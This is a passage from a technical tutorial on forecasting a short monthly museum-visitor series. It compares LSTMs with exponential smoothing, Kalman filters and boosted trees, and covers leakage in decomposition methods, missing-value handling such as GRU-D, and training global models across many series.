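This gives $K \approx 0.095$. The best forecaster here is therefore simple exponential smoothing with a weight of about 0.095, which moves a running level that fraction of the way towards each new value. If the noise is normally distributed, no other method that uses only past measurements can beat it, linear or not. Its mean squared error is $P + R \approx 0.00111$.

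| Forecast | Mean squared error | Excess over the floor |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the last value | 0.00201 | 82% |
| Exponential smoothing, weight 0.3 | 0.00120 | 8% |
| Exponential smoothing, weight 0.05 | 0.00113 | 2% |
| Best weighting of the last 12 values only | 0.00113 | 2% |
| Exponential smoothing, weight 0.095 | 0.00111 | 0% |

About 45% of the naive forecast's squared error is therefore removable, and any network has to compete with a one-parameter model in removing it. The parameter also doesn't need to be set precisely, since a weight about half the correct size raises the error by 2%.

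An LSTM could look very good on this series if a paper compared it only with the naive baseline, which repeats the last value. Suppose the LSTM behaves like a regression with 10 effective parameters and learns from 90 windows. By the earlier formula, its squared error would be about 11% above the floor, or 0.00123. That is 39% lower than the naive baseline's error, but still higher than the error of exponential smoothing with a badly chosen weight.

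For the museum, $Q$ and $R$ are unknown, but the forecaster can check whether the best baseline's errors still contain a pattern. If one month's error helps predict the next month's, some of the error can be removed. With 100 months of data, the correlation between neighbouring errors has to exceed about 0.2 to be distinguishable from chance, and using a correlation of 0.2 would cut the squared error by only 4%. The check misses weaker patterns and all nonlinear ones. Trying several different kinds of model also helps a little. If they all reach about the same error, it is probably close to the lowest possible with the inputs they share.

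### An LSTM against a classifier that knows the process

Sunil and Balasingam (2026) used their LSTM to classify sequences from this random walk, not to forecast it. The sequences came from two versions of the process that differed only in one noise variance, and the LSTM had to identify which version had produced each one.

They compared the LSTM with two other classifiers. The first, the reference, is given the true variances. It runs the level-tracking rule above, called a Kalman filter, under each version and picks the version that makes the sequence more probable. No classifier can improve on this. The second is given only the form of the process and estimates its parameters from the training sequences by expectation-maximisation (EM), which alternates between estimating the hidden levels from the current parameters and re-estimating the parameters from those levels. They ran EM from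 50 random starting points for each version and kept the best fit. The LSTM had 16 units and received only the sequences and their labels. It was trained for at most 100 epochs with a learning rate of 0.001.

Every result is an average over 100 simulation runs, with a newly trained network each time. In the two noise sweeps, each run had 500 training sequences and 500 test sequences of 120 values.

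| What they varied | The two versions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Process noise | $Q$ of 0.00001 against 0.00001 to 0.1 | EM soon approaches the reference; the LSTM improves more slowly |
| Measurement noise | $R$ of 0.00001 against 0.00001 to 0.1 | EM becomes accurate at large gaps; the LSTM stays near chance over much of the range |
| Sequence length, from 10 values up | $Q$ of 0.00001 against 0.00002 | Both start just above chance and improve gradually; neither reaches 100% |
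| Number of training sequences | $Q$ of 0.00001 against 0.00002 | The reference reaches about 65%; the LSTM levels off well below it and below EM |

The accuracy ceiling is only 65% because the two versions in the last two rows are so alike. The best one-step forecaster has a squared error of 0.00111 on the first and 0.00115 on the second, a difference of 4%, and a classifier has only 120 values to tell them apart. Here too, results should be judged against the irreducible error, since a classifier with 63% accuracy would be close to the best possible.

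Since more training sequences did not help, Sunil and Balasingam conclude that the LSTM lacked "structural priors" (built-in assumptions about how the data arise). Their result is consistent with that explanation, but also with others.

The comparison favours EM, as they acknowledge. EM assumes exactly the kind of process that generated the data, with the correct number of hidden states. In the sweeps over sequence length and training size, EM's random starting points also came from ranges that contain the true parameters. EM would lose some of this advantage on a real series, where the level might jump or the noise might grow with the season, but the experiment can't show how much.

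The network may also have been too small or poorly trained. They report a single configuration and no tuning, and they note that a deeper network or added convolutional layers might do better. Accuracy levels off as the data grow whether a network lacks capacity or the right assumptions. Accuracy on the training sequences would help to separate the two explanations, but they report only test accuracy. Poor accuracy on the training sequences would mean that the network was underfitting, and a larger one might close some of the gap.

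Classification is also harder for an LSTM here than forecasting. The best forecast is a weighted average of past values, which a single unit can approximate with a forget gate near 0.905 and an input gate near 0.095. To classify a series, the network has to measure the size of its fluctuations, and reversing the sign of every value doesn't change the correct class. A weighted average can't measure this, so the network must use its gates to compute something like a sum of squares. An LSTM that fails to classify a series might still forecast it well, though it could at best match exponential smoothing.

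According to the paper's abstract, the LSTM plateaus at every sequence length and training size when the versions differ only in measurement noise, but the sweeps over sequence length and training size both varied the process noise.

*StoxLSTM* (2025) provides some independent support for the idea that structure helps. It adds a hidden state that evolves with random noise, much like $x_t$ above, to an extended version of the LSTM. Removing the randomness from that state made forecasts worse, especially on the more random datasets. For the museum, the easiest way to supply structure is still to fit exponential smoothing, which assumes a drifting level from the start.

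### Noisy inputs, noisy targets and outliers

In a window table, each measurement is the target in one row and an input in the next twelve, and noise in it causes different problems in each role.

Noise in the inputs reduces the weight a fitted model gives them. Suppose the true level of visits has variance 36, each count adds noise with variance 16, and next month's level equals this month's. A regression on last month's count will then have a slope of 36/(36 + 16) = 0.69 instead of 1. This slope is right for forecasting as long as future counts are just as noisy. If a museum replaces hand counts with more accurate turnstiles, a network trained on the old counts will respond too weakly to the new ones.

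Symmetric noise in the targets doesn't shift the forecasts on average, but it means the model needs more data to learn. In the regression formulas, estimating $p$ parameters from $n$ rows adds $p\sigma^2/n$ to the expected squared error. Doubling the standard deviation of the noise quadruples that added error, and the museum would need four times as many windows to offset it.

Outliers are worse because squaring makes large errors count disproportionately. If the burst pipe in month 37 leaves the count 40 thousand below the forecast, that one month adds 1,600 to the total squared error, as much as 100 ordinary months with errors of 4 thousand. Training will change the weights a lot to reduce that error.

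A robust loss limits this influence. The absolute error grows in proportion to the miss. The Huber loss is squared for small errors and linear beyond a threshold $\delta$:

$$L(e) = \begin{cases}\tfrac12 e^2 & |e|\le\delta\\ \delta\left(|e|-\tfrac12\delta\right) & |e|>\delta\end{cases}$$

A third option, the ε-insensitive loss, ignores errors smaller than ε and counts only the excess over ε for larger ones. *Two-stage variational mode decomposition and support vector regression for streamflow forecasting* (Zuo, Luo and colleagues, 2020) uses it to forecast monthly river flow. In the table, the thresholds are $\delta = 6$ and $\varepsilon = 2$. The last column compares how strongly the two errors affect the forecast during training, as measured by the slope of the loss.

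| Loss | Error of 4 | Error of 40 | Push from the outlier, relative to the ordinary error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared | 16 | 1,600 | 10 times |
| Huber | 8 | 222 | 1.5 times |
| Absolute | 4 | 40 | the same |
| ε-insensitive | 2 | 38 | the same |

If the unusual months come from popular exhibitions and not burst pipes, the museum wants the network to learn from them, but a robust loss will train it to forecast a typical month. Robust losses also protect only against errors in the targets. The faulty count in month 37 is still an input for months 38 to 49, so the forecaster should replace it or add a column that flags it.

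Rescaling can let one bad value distort the whole series. Bachtis, Berman and Schelpe (2025), in *Modeling financial time series with φ⁴ quantum field theory*, rescale data using the lowest and highest values and note that this is not robust to outliers. If the museum's counts run from 30 to 60 thousand and a typing error adds a count of 600 thousand, rescaling to the range from 0 to 1 puts all the real counts in about the lowest 5%. Dividing by the spread of the middle half of the data avoids this.

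### A tuned LSTM on Apple's daily returns

In that study, Bachtis and colleagues mainly wanted to test a model borrowed from physics, which learns the joint distribution of 150 consecutive daily returns. They used it to forecast Apple's next daily price change from October to December 2024, and compared it with a linear regression and an LSTM. They tuned six LSTM settings with Optuna, a program that uses earlier results to select the next settings to try. The search selected two layers of 32 units and 30% dropout, and they trained the network for 500 epochs.

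The LSTM had the highest mean absolute error of the three models. The physics model had the lowest, beating the regression at every regression window up to 400 days. The researchers attribute the LSTM's error to the high level of noise, which makes an LSTM overfit when it has little training data. Their explanation is consistent with the setup, in which the network had about 13,000 parameters and 80 training examples, or about 160 parameters per example, and neighbouring examples shared 149 of their 150 returns.

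The test was not quite even, because they refitted the regression every day but trained the other two models once per two-week period. The LSTM therefore received the latest two weeks as inputs but was never trained on them. To validate the physics model, they held out 10 of the 80 examples at random. If the Optuna search used the same kind of split, nearly every validation example had a close copy in the training set, so the search would have favoured settings that let the model memorise the training data.

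Three months is also only about 64 trading days. By the earlier formula, each model's mean absolute error has a standard error of roughly 9%, and daily returns have more extreme values than the formula assumes. The study also lacks a baseline forecast of zero change, so readers can't tell whether any of the three models found a pattern. It does show that automated tuning can't make up for having only 80 overlapping examples of a very noisy series. This is less relevant to the museum, where the seasonal pattern gives a model something to learn.

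### Denoising by decomposition

Many papers try to remove the noise before training. Lu and Zhang (2026), in *A decomposition-integration framework coupling singular spectrum analysis with a volatility-adaptive LSTM*, argue that networks trained directly on raw prices memorise noise along with the signal. Such papers usually split the series into components that add up to the original, ranging from fast oscillations to a slow trend. Empirical mode decomposition, for example, draws one curve through the peaks and another through the troughs, subtracts their average from the series, and repeats until only a fast oscillation is left. It then removes that oscillation from the original series and starts again on the remainder. Wavelets, variational mode decomposition and singular spectrum analysis split the series in other ways. The forecaster then trains a model on each component, sometimes after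 discarding the fastest ones as noise, and adds up the forecasts.

Denoising can help a model estimate the level, but it can't lower the irreducible error, because next month's count will still include next month's noise. Exponential smoothing also denoises the series, using only past values.

Most of these methods also use future values. A centred moving average is the simplest example. Suppose the museum had 46, 50 and 58 thousand visitors in months 81, 82 and 83. The three-month average centred on month 82 is 51.33. A network that receives the counts for months 81 and 82 and this "denoised" value can compute month 83 exactly, by multiplying the average by 3 and subtracting 46 and 50. In a decomposition, each component depends on neighbouring months in a more complicated way, but later months still affect earlier values.

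Adding new data to a series and decomposing it again can change the components for earlier dates. Niyogi (2023), in *A Novel Method Combines Moving Fronts, Data Decomposition and Deep Learning*, shows this with 152 yearly totals of Indian summer rainfall. Adding 1902 and then 1903 to the record for 1871 to 1901 changed the component values for earlier years. Zuo and colleagues found the same with 66 years of monthly river flow, where adding one month changed the components near the end of the series. *Tourist arrival forecasting with game-theoretic social influence weighting and deep learning* contains a proof that a wavelet transform of the full sample leaks future information.

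Decomposing the whole series before splitting it into training and test months therefore leaks information about the test values into the model's inputs. In a 2015 comparison on monthly streamflow by Zhang, Peng and colleagues, six decomposition models beat the plain models when the decomposition included the test data, but did worse than them in genuine forecasting.

Jiang, Wu and Chen (2024), in *Revisiting the Efficacy of Signal Decomposition in AI-based Time Series Prediction*, tested LSTMs on six series, including wave height, wind speed and temperature. The plain LSTM beat, on all six, a forecast that repeats the last value. Decomposing the whole series first, including the values to be forecast, greatly reduced the errors, by 91.4% for wave height with singular spectrum analysis. When the decomposition used only data from before each forecast, every method did slightly worse than the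 plain LSTM. Most of the false gain came from the fastest-varying component, which holds the most information about the next value.

The slight loss may make clean decomposition look worse than it is. Jiang and colleagues' description suggests that they decomposed the training months all at once and recomputed the components only for the test months. The network would then have trained on components that contained information about the next value and been tested on components that did not. Zuo and colleagues deal with this mismatch by adding later months one at a time, decomposing again after each, and mixing some of the resulting examples into the training data. Their model beat ARIMA and an LSTM without decomposition at three stations on the Wei River in China, with 792 months of data per station, about eight times the length of the museum's record.

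Niyogi's simpler remedy is to keep, for each year, only the component values from the decomposition that ended in that year, so later data never alter them. His LSTM explained 86% of the variance in the test years, which is hard to believe because he found almost no correlation between one year's rainfall and another's, no trend and no cycle. Strong nonlinear patterns could produce that accuracy, but another leak seems at least as likely.

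The best evidence for clean decomposition is more recent and comes from much longer series. *VMDNet* (Feng, Tao and colleagues, 2025) decomposes each input window separately, so no later value can affect the result. On three and a half years of hourly electricity demand in Poland, removing the decomposition raised the squared error from 0.231 to 0.249, or 7.8%. Some of that difference may come from network size, because the version without decomposition also had one decoder instead of several parallel ones. Keeping the decomposition but merging its components before decoding gave an error of 0.274, worse than with no decomposition. Each window holds 336 hours, or 14 daily cycles. The museum's 12-month window holds only one yearly cycle, which is too little to separate the season from the trend.

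### A stock-market example

Akşehir and Kılıç (2024), in *A new denoising approach based on mode decomposition*, forecast the next day's closing value of four stock indices, using about 2,400 days of each. They decompose the closing prices and measure how irregular each component is. If a component accounts for more than 20% of the total irregularity, they decompose it again to recover useful information, then discard whatever is still too irregular. They train a support vector regression on the smoothest remaining component and an LSTM on each of the others. On the S&P 500 with five days of input, the typical error (RMSE) was 6.90 points with decomposition alone, 6.12 when they discarded the irregular components without decomposing them again, and 5.25 with the second decomposition.

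The example does leak. They decompose each full series of closing prices and scale the components to run from 0 to 1 before splitting the data into 90% for training and 10% for testing, so both the components and the scaling contain information from the test days. They cite *A Prediction Method with Data Leakage Suppression for Time Series* by Liu, Chen and colleagues (2022), which warns against smoothing a whole series before splitting it.

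The size of the errors also points to a leak. At its 2019 level, the S&P 500 often moves by more than 20 points in a day, so an error of 5.25 points would mean predicting most of the next day's move from past prices. The paper includes no naive forecast and no model without decomposition, either of which would have shown how extraordinary this accuracy is. Some of the scores are also inconsistent. For the S&P 500, the paper reports an average error of 4.11 points and an average percentage error of 1.91. Even at the lowest price in the data, 1,022.58, an error of 4.11 points is only 0.4%, so the two figures can't both describe the closing price.

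Researchers keep publishing models of this kind. *DSTNet* (2026) reviews several recent decomposition models for stocks and finds that none is guaranteed to be free of leakage. Lu and Zhang report errors 60 to 70% lower than a standard LSTM's on five stock series. A gap that large could come from a weak LSTM or a strong new model, and comparing both models with a no-change forecast would help to tell which.

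Leakage does more harm in small datasets, according to earlier work cited in *A Novel Framework for Significant Wave Height Prediction* (2025). If the museum's forecaster still wants to try denoising, the safe procedure is to repeat the decomposition at every forecast origin, using only the months up to that point, and to score the forecasts against the raw counts. The test should also include the same network without the decomposition. This adds one more candidate to the earlier plan, which would still have the same 12 validation months for choosing among them.

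## Handling missing values and uneven time gaps

The museum's record has been complete so far, but visitor counters break and old ledgers go missing. Gaps harm a network's forecasts more than a simple model's, because a single missing month makes every window that contains it incomplete.

### How gaps shrink a small dataset

Suppose each month has a 10% chance of being missing, independently of the others. A window of 12 inputs and one target is complete with probability 0.9¹³ ≈ 0.25, so about 22 of the museum's 88 windows are usable. Losing a tenth of the counts costs the LSTM three quarters of its training examples. A regression on lags 1 and 12 needs only three counts per row, so it keeps far more of its data:

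| Share of months missing | LSTM windows, 12 inputs (of 88) | LSTM windows, 24 inputs (of 76) | Regression rows, lags 1 and 12 (of 88) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45 | 21 | 75 |
| 10% | 22 | 5 | 64 |
| 20% | 5 | fewer than 1 | 45 |

The arrangement of the gaps also matters. If the counter fails for ten consecutive months near the middle of the record, the gap spoils only 22 windows and leaves 66.

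The forecaster can avoid losing most of these windows by filling missing inputs with estimates and dropping only the windows whose target is missing. This keeps about 79 windows at a 10% missing rate. Filling the targets too would partly train the network to reproduce the filling method.

### What a Kalman filter does at a gap

Some models don't need missing values to be filled in. One is the noisy random walk from the previous section, whose steps have variance $Q$ and whose measurement noise has variance $R$. It is a simple state-space model (a model with a hidden state and noisy measurements). Each month, the Kalman filter moves its estimate of the level a fraction $K = P/(P+R)$ of the way towards the new count, then adds $Q$ to the estimate's error variance $P$. When a count is missing, it only adds $Q$.

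Take $Q = 1$ and $R = 12$, for which $P$ settles at 4 when nothing is missing. The one-month forecast error then has variance $P + R = 16$, the museum's usual figure. Starting from a level of 50 thousand, with the seasonal pattern already removed:

| Month | Count | $P$ before the count | $K$ | Level afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | 54 | 4 | 0.25 | 51 |
| 42 | missing | 4 | none | 51 |
| 43 | missing | 5 | none | 51 |
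| 44 | 57 | 6 | 0.33 | 53 |
| 45 | 49 | 5 | 0.29 | 51.8 |

The level stays put through the gap while its uncertainty grows, so the first count afterwards gets more weight than usual. Software estimates $Q$ and $R$ by maximising the probability of the counts that did arrive:

$$\ln L = -\frac12 \sum_{t\ \text{observed}} \left[\ln\bigl(2\pi(P_t+R)\bigr) + \frac{(y_t-\ell_t)^2}{P_t+R}\right]$$

Here $\ell_t$ is the level estimate just before month $t$. A missing month adds no term, so a record with ten gaps still has 90 counts for fitting the model. Uneven spacing is no harder to handle. If the next measurement comes after 2.5 months, the variance grows by $2.5Q$ instead of $Q$.

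ARIMA models can also be written in state-space form, which is why `auto.arima` in R accepts gaps. The `ets` function instead uses only the longest unbroken stretch of data. With ten gaps scattered across 100 months, that stretch averages about 25 months. In a comparison of an LSTM on filled data with `ets` on the raw series, `ets` may therefore be fitted to only about a quarter of the record.

The filter assumes that the gaps are unrelated to the counts. If the counter tends to fail in the busiest months, the estimated level will be too low.

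### Filling the gaps for a recurrent network

An LSTM needs a number at every step. Suppose the August visitor count is missing. July had 62 thousand visitors, September had 48, last August had 66, and the average month has 50. Filling the gap with the average gives 50, carrying July's value forward gives 62, linear interpolation gives 55, and reusing last August's value gives 66. For a seasonal series, the value from the same month last year is probably the most sensible.

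Interpolation can also leak the value being forecast. A window that predicts September would contain the filled August value of 55 and the July count of 62, from which a model could recover the September count exactly, as 2 × 55 − 62 = 48. Interpolation is safe only when the values on both sides of the gap were available at the forecast date, so a gap at the end of a window needs one of the other methods.

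None of these fills marks which values are real. The usual remedy is to add two inputs at each step: an indicator that is 1 for a real count and 0 for a filled one, and the time since the last real count. For an LSTM with 8 units, this raises the number of weights in the layer from 320 to 384. The network then has to learn from the data how much an old value should affect the forecast.

### GRU-D's learned decay

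Che, Purushotham and colleagues (2016), in *Recurrent Neural Networks for Multivariate Time Series with Missing Values*, build that kind of forgetting into the network. Their GRU-D modifies the gated recurrent unit (GRU), a relative of the LSTM with two gates and a single state. For one variable, let $m_t$ be the indicator, $\delta_t$ the time since the last observation, $x_{\text{last}}$ that observation and $\bar x$ the training average. GRU-D replaces the input with

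$$\hat x_t = m_t x_t + (1-m_t)\bigl[\gamma_t x_{\text{last}} + (1-\gamma_t)\bar x\bigr], \qquad \gamma_t = \exp\{-\max(0,\ w\delta_t + b)\}$$

Training chooses $w$ and $b$ along with the other weights. With $w = 0.3$, $b = 0$, a last count of 62 and an average of 50, the fill moves back to the average as the gap lengthens:

| Months since the last count | $\gamma$ | GRU-D's fill | Last value carried forward |
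|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.74 | 58.9 | 62 |
| 3 | 0.41 | 54.9 | 62 |
| 6 | 0.17 | 52.0 | 62 |

A second decay, with its own weights, shrinks the hidden state before each step. At a rate of 0.1 a month, a hidden value of 0.5 falls to 0.37 after three months without data. The gates also receive the missing-value indicator. Che and colleagues note that the same decays would work in an LSTM.

The input decay follows the same rule as a first-order autoregression. With a coefficient of 0.74, the autoregression forecasts the value $k$ months after the last count as the average plus $0.74^k$ times the difference between that count and the average, which gives the same three fills. GRU-D learns this rule for many variables at once, together with the rest of the network.

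Returning to an average makes sense for body temperature or blood pressure, which the body regulates. It makes less sense for a museum, where the estimate for a missing August should be typical of August, so the forecaster would have to remove the seasonal pattern first. The network would also have to learn the decay from only the museum's ten gaps, most of them one month long. Even on intensive-care records, Che and colleagues found that the learned input decay was almost constant for most of the 33 variables, with a few exceptions such as temperature and respiration rate.

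### Continuous-time networks

Another approach lets the hidden state change continuously between observations. A neural ordinary differential equation (ODE) uses a network $f$ to compute the state's rate of change, $dz/dt = f(z)$, and a numerical solver computes the state at any time. In the latent ODE of *Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* (2018), each series has its own starting state and all series share one $f$. *A Survey on Principles, Models and Methods for Learning from Irregularly Sampled* (2020) points out that this first version could handle irregular times but not moments when only some of the variables had values. The ODE-RNN in *Latent ODEs for Irregularly-Sampled Time Series* (2019) lets the state follow an ODE between observations and updates it with an ordinary recurrent step at each observation, so it needs neither a time grid nor filled-in values.

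Kidger, Morrill and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Controlled Differential Equations for Irregular Time Series*, object that an ODE's starting point fixes its whole path, which leaves no way for later observations to adjust it. They draw a curve $X$ through the observations and let changes in the curve drive the state:

$$z(t) = z(t_0) + \int_{t_0}^{t} f(z(s))\,dX(s)$$

Drawing that curve requires later observations, though, so the original version cannot forecast in real time. *Neural Controlled Differential Equations for Online Prediction Tasks* (2021) adapts the method to do so.

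Differential-equation networks need many series that follow the same smooth dynamics. Klötergens, Yalavarthi and colleagues (2025) give the best idea of how many in *Physiome-ODE*. They first tested four of these networks on the four datasets that most papers use, one of climate records and three of hospital records. Their baseline was a graph network restricted to one constant forecast per variable for each series. It beat all four networks on two of the hospital datasets. On the third, the best of the four beat the baseline by less than the spread between runs (squared error of 0.531 against 0.543). A differential-equation network won clearly only on the climate data.

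The researchers suspected that the data were the problem, since nobody can predict blood glucose without knowing what a patient eats. So they simulated 50 datasets from published biological equations, each with 2,000 series, and deleted 80% of the observations. On these datasets, LinODEnet, an ODE-based network, had the best average rank at 2.10, compared with 2.20 for the unrestricted graph network and 2.86 for the constant forecast. Two of the other three differential-equation networks ranked below the constant forecast, even though differential equations had produced every series.

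A continuous-time network, such as an ODE-based model, would offer the museum almost no benefit. Klötergens and colleagues chose 2,000 series as the smallest dataset that would reveal the strengths of complex ODE-based models, and they warn that other models may do better with less data. The museum has one series. Its monthly counts are also totals, not snapshots of something that changes smoothly, and they are evenly spaced apart from the gaps.

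### When a missing value carries information

If the museum's counter fails at random, the gaps contain no information about the missing counts. A missing test in a hospital record is informative, because the doctor has usually judged that the patient doesn't need it.

Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014), in *Hidden in plain sight*, studied 10,000 patients who had received anaesthesia. Patients in class 4 of the anaesthetists' health scale, who are severely ill, had laboratory results on 5.05 times as many days as the healthy patients in class 1. Keeping only well-documented patients therefore produces a sicker sample, and dropping incomplete windows can bias a forecasting model in the same way. The timing of tests is also informative, because hospital staff usually take routine samples early in the morning and a test at an odd hour suggests that someone is worried about the patient.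 According to the review *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine*, the hour of an order sometimes predicts death better than the test result does.

Several researchers have measured this signal by training boosted trees on the pattern of missing values alone. The scores below are AUROCs, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5. The first three rows come from *A Statistical Approach for Modeling Irregular Multivariate Time Series with Missing Observations* (Nie, Wu and Kuo, 2026), and the last from *TWICE* (2026).

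| Task | Stays | Missing pattern only | Best boosted trees with the values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis, PhysioNet 2019 | 40,336 | 0.942 | 0.956 |
| Death in hospital, PhysioNet 2012 | 11,988 | 0.709 | 0.857 |
| Death in hospital, MIMIC-III | 21,139 | 0.702 | 0.859 |
| Average of 19 intensive-care tasks | not comparable | 0.775 | 0.835 |

The sepsis result is striking, but part of it may be an artefact. Nie and colleagues label a whole record by whether sepsis occurred at any point, so the input can include tests that doctors ordered after they suspected sepsis. They also pad shorter records with zeros, which reveals each record's length to the tree models. On a set of motion-sensor recordings, the pattern of missing values did not help, as expected, because researchers had deleted 60% of the readings at random.

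Missing-value indicators can make predictions worse when they carry no information. Che and colleagues removed values from 378 recordings of hand gestures, varying how strongly the missing rate was related to the label. The GRU with added indicators and time gaps did well when the relation was strong but failed when it was weak, presumably because the extra inputs made it easier to overfit. GRU-D did best whether the relation was strong or weak.

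Indicators of missing values can be useful, but they also reflect a particular hospital's testing habits, so a change in its testing policy could ruin a model that relies on them. Ill, Proios and colleagues (2026) raise this risk in *SLICES* and note that their benchmark does not test any model on a hospital whose labels the model hasn't seen.

### Recurrent networks against simpler models in intensive care

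Che and colleagues tested GRU-D on predicting death in hospital from the first 48 hours of data. They used 19,714 admissions from the MIMIC-III database, with 1,716 deaths, and a smaller PhysioNet set with 554 deaths.

| Model | AUROC, MIMIC-III | AUROC, PhysioNet |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression with indicators | 0.772 | 0.763 |
| Support vector machine with indicators | 0.815 | 0.828 |
| Random forest with indicators | 0.829 | 0.816 |
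| LSTM, gaps filled with the average | 0.814 | 0.803 |
| GRU, gaps filled with the average | 0.819 | 0.820 |
| GRU with indicators and time gaps | 0.838 | 0.816 |
| GRU-D | 0.853 | 0.842 |

GRU-D came first on both datasets. On the smaller one, its lead over the support vector machine was only 0.014, about the size of the variation between test folds, and adding indicators to the plain GRU didn't help. In tests on subsets of the MIMIC-III data with as few as 2,000 admissions, GRU-D was reported as best on the larger subsets, while the simpler models gained little from extra data. So a recurrent network's lead here depends on having many patients.

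The simpler models may also have had poor inputs. On MIMIC-III they received 99 variables every two hours, which makes 4,752 columns with indicators. Nie and colleagues reduced each variable to four numbers, the average and spread of its values and of the changes between consecutive observations. On PhysioNet 2012, which has under 10,000 training stays, this gave 148 columns, compared with up to 8,170 for the full time grid. Logistic regression scored 0.732 on the grid with interpolated gaps and 0.843 on the summaries.

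That logistic regression beat the 0.819 that Nie and colleagues quote for GRU-D on the same dataset. XGBoost on the summaries reached 0.857 there without any tuning. On MIMIC-III, which is larger, GRU-D and XGBoost practically tied at 0.857 and 0.859, and a latent ODE scored 0.809. Nie and colleagues took the neural networks' scores from earlier papers instead of rerunning the models, so small differences mean little. XGBoost's lead of 0.038 over GRU-D on the smaller dataset is harder to dismiss, though it is still a comparison across papers.

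The filling method made little difference to the boosted trees' scores as long as it used each patient's own values. On MIMIC-III, XGBoost scored 0.857 with the last value carried forward and 0.859 with linear interpolation, but only 0.833 with the overall average.

Ill and colleagues offer a fairer test, because they trained every model themselves on the same patients. They used 74,829 stays from the MIMIC-IV database and 132,686 from eICU. The models received 24 hours of input, with 85 to 89% of the hourly cells empty. The study reports the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which suits rare outcomes. Random guessing would score about the same as the share of positive cases, which is under 2% for death the next day.

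| Outcome | Data | GRU-D | XGBoost | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death the next day | MIMIC-IV | 0.480 | 0.402 | 0.449 |
| Death the next day | eICU | 0.397 | 0.315 | 0.351 |
| Death in hospital | MIMIC-IV | 0.577 | 0.577 | 0.565 |
| Death in hospital | eICU | 0.484 | 0.482 | 0.474 |
| Kidney injury the next day | MIMIC-IV | 0.661 | 0.729 | 0.693 |
| Kidney injury the next day | eICU | 0.510 | 0.569 | 0.554 |

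GRU-D clearly outperformed XGBoost at predicting death the next day, perhaps because the order and timing of the last few measurements matter most for that task. XGBoost was better at predicting kidney injury, by a similar margin. Its inputs were eight summaries per variable, including the minimum, and kidney injury is defined by comparing later creatinine levels with the minimum in the first 24 hours. XGBoost therefore received this baseline directly, while the networks had to extract it from the measurements. The recurrent networks had no advantage in predicting death at any later point in the stay.

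Even the smaller database had about 52,000 training stays. Ill and colleagues also trained the Transformer on 1% of them, 522 stays, and its score for predicting death in hospital on MIMIC-IV fell from 0.565 to 0.439. They didn't repeat this for GRU-D or XGBoost, though that comparison would be the most useful one for someone with a small dataset.

### Forecasting with gaps

Most of the clinical tasks are classification. In forecasting, models built for irregular data have a mixed record. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BITS*, compared 16 such models, including GRU-D, with ordinary forecasting networks on 11 datasets. The specialised models did better on average, but by the squared errors in their tables, an ordinary network had the lowest error on five datasets. On the climate records, which have a high missing rate, an ordinary network called DUET had an error of 49.0, against 50.5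 for the best specialised model and 69.0 for GRU-D. On the sparse PhysioNet records, the best specialised model had a much lower error than the others, at 0.47, against 0.96 for GRU-D and 1.01 for the best ordinary network.

GRU-D came within 1% of the lowest error on a dataset of world news events, where observations are relatively plentiful. The benchmark doesn't include a seasonal naive forecast, exponential smoothing or boosted trees, so it can't show whether any of these networks forecasts better than those simpler methods.

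Adding a separate network to fill the gaps doesn't reliably help either. *Revisiting Multivariate Time Series Forecasting with Missing Values* (2025) deletes between 20 and 70% of the values in 11 datasets. In one example, on road-traffic data with 40% missing, filling the gaps with a network called TimesNet raised the mean absolute error of a strong forecaster, TimeXer, from 0.125 to 0.135. It lowered the error of DLinear, a simple linear model, from 0.156 to 0.148, but that was still worse than TimeXer without filling. *Investigating a Model-Agnostic and Imputation-Free Approach for Irregularly-Sampled Multivariate Time-Series Modeling* (2025) tested a method that skips filling, with 60 to 70% of values missing. The method mostly matched models that received filled data and was slightly better at the longest horizon.

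Many published results are also for an easier problem than the museum's. *Merlin* (2025) points out that existing methods are generally trained on complete data and only later applied to data with gaps, and that they need a separate model for each missing rate. The museum has only incomplete data to train on.

The forecaster can still test filling methods by hiding some of the known counts. The hidden months should follow the pattern of the real gaps, because a mismatch can lead to a worse choice of method. In *The Effect of Missingness-Pattern Mismatch on Method Selection for Time-Series Classification*, Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2026) chose among three classifiers on 64 datasets, using validation data with either scattered gaps or one long gap, then tested the choice on data with the same or the other pattern. Choosing on the wrong pattern barely lowered accuracy when 5% of values were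 missing, but lowered it by 2.5 percentage points at 30%. Nearly all of the loss came from choosing on data with one long gap and testing on data with scattered gaps.

A seasonal ARIMA fitted to the raw record, gaps included, is a sensible start for the museum. If the forecaster still wants to try an LSTM, it takes little work to fill each gap with the value from a year earlier and add an indicator for filled months. The LSTM's error should include only months with a real count. The forecaster should also run the LSTM once without the indicator, since ten gaps may be too few for the network to learn anything about them.

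## Adding data: training on many series or starting from a pretrained model

The museum's LSTM has 88 training windows, and tuning cannot add more. The forecaster can add data by training one network on the records of many museums, or by starting from a network pretrained on a large collection of unrelated series.

### Why a shared model can afford more parameters

Suppose 100 museums share their records, each 100 months long, for a total of 8,800 training windows. A 32-unit LSTM trained only on the museum's own record has about 50 weights per window, while a global LSTM of the same size, trained on all 100 records, has about 0.5.

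By the earlier regression formula, estimating the four parameters of a third-order autoregression from one museum's 97 rows adds about 4.1% to the expected squared error. If all 100 museums share one autoregression, it can use 36 lags. That leaves 64 rows per museum, or 6,400 in total, so estimating its 37 parameters adds only 0.6%. But the same weights have to suit every museum.

Montero-Manso and Hyndman prove that, despite this restriction, some single function can give exactly the same forecasts for the whole set as any method that fits a separate model to each series. The 100 museums have 100 different histories, so a function that receives a whole history can return the forecast that the museum's own model would have made. If two museums had identical histories, the separate models would also be identical, so their forecasts would be the same. This does not hold for ordinary regression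 problems, because two problems can have the same inputs and different targets.

The proof guarantees only that the function exists. The function could be as crude as a lookup table with 100 entries, and training an LSTM may never find it or anything as good. The proof also assumes that the function receives the full history. If two museums had the same counts over the last 12 months but different counts before that, their local models could give different forecasts for next month, while a global model with a 12-month window must give both the same one. A global model therefore tends to need a longer window than the local models it replaces.

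To compare how badly the two approaches can overfit, Montero-Manso and Hyndman use a standard bound from learning theory:

$$E_{\text{out}} < E_{\text{in}} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln M + \ln(2/\delta)}{2NK}}$$

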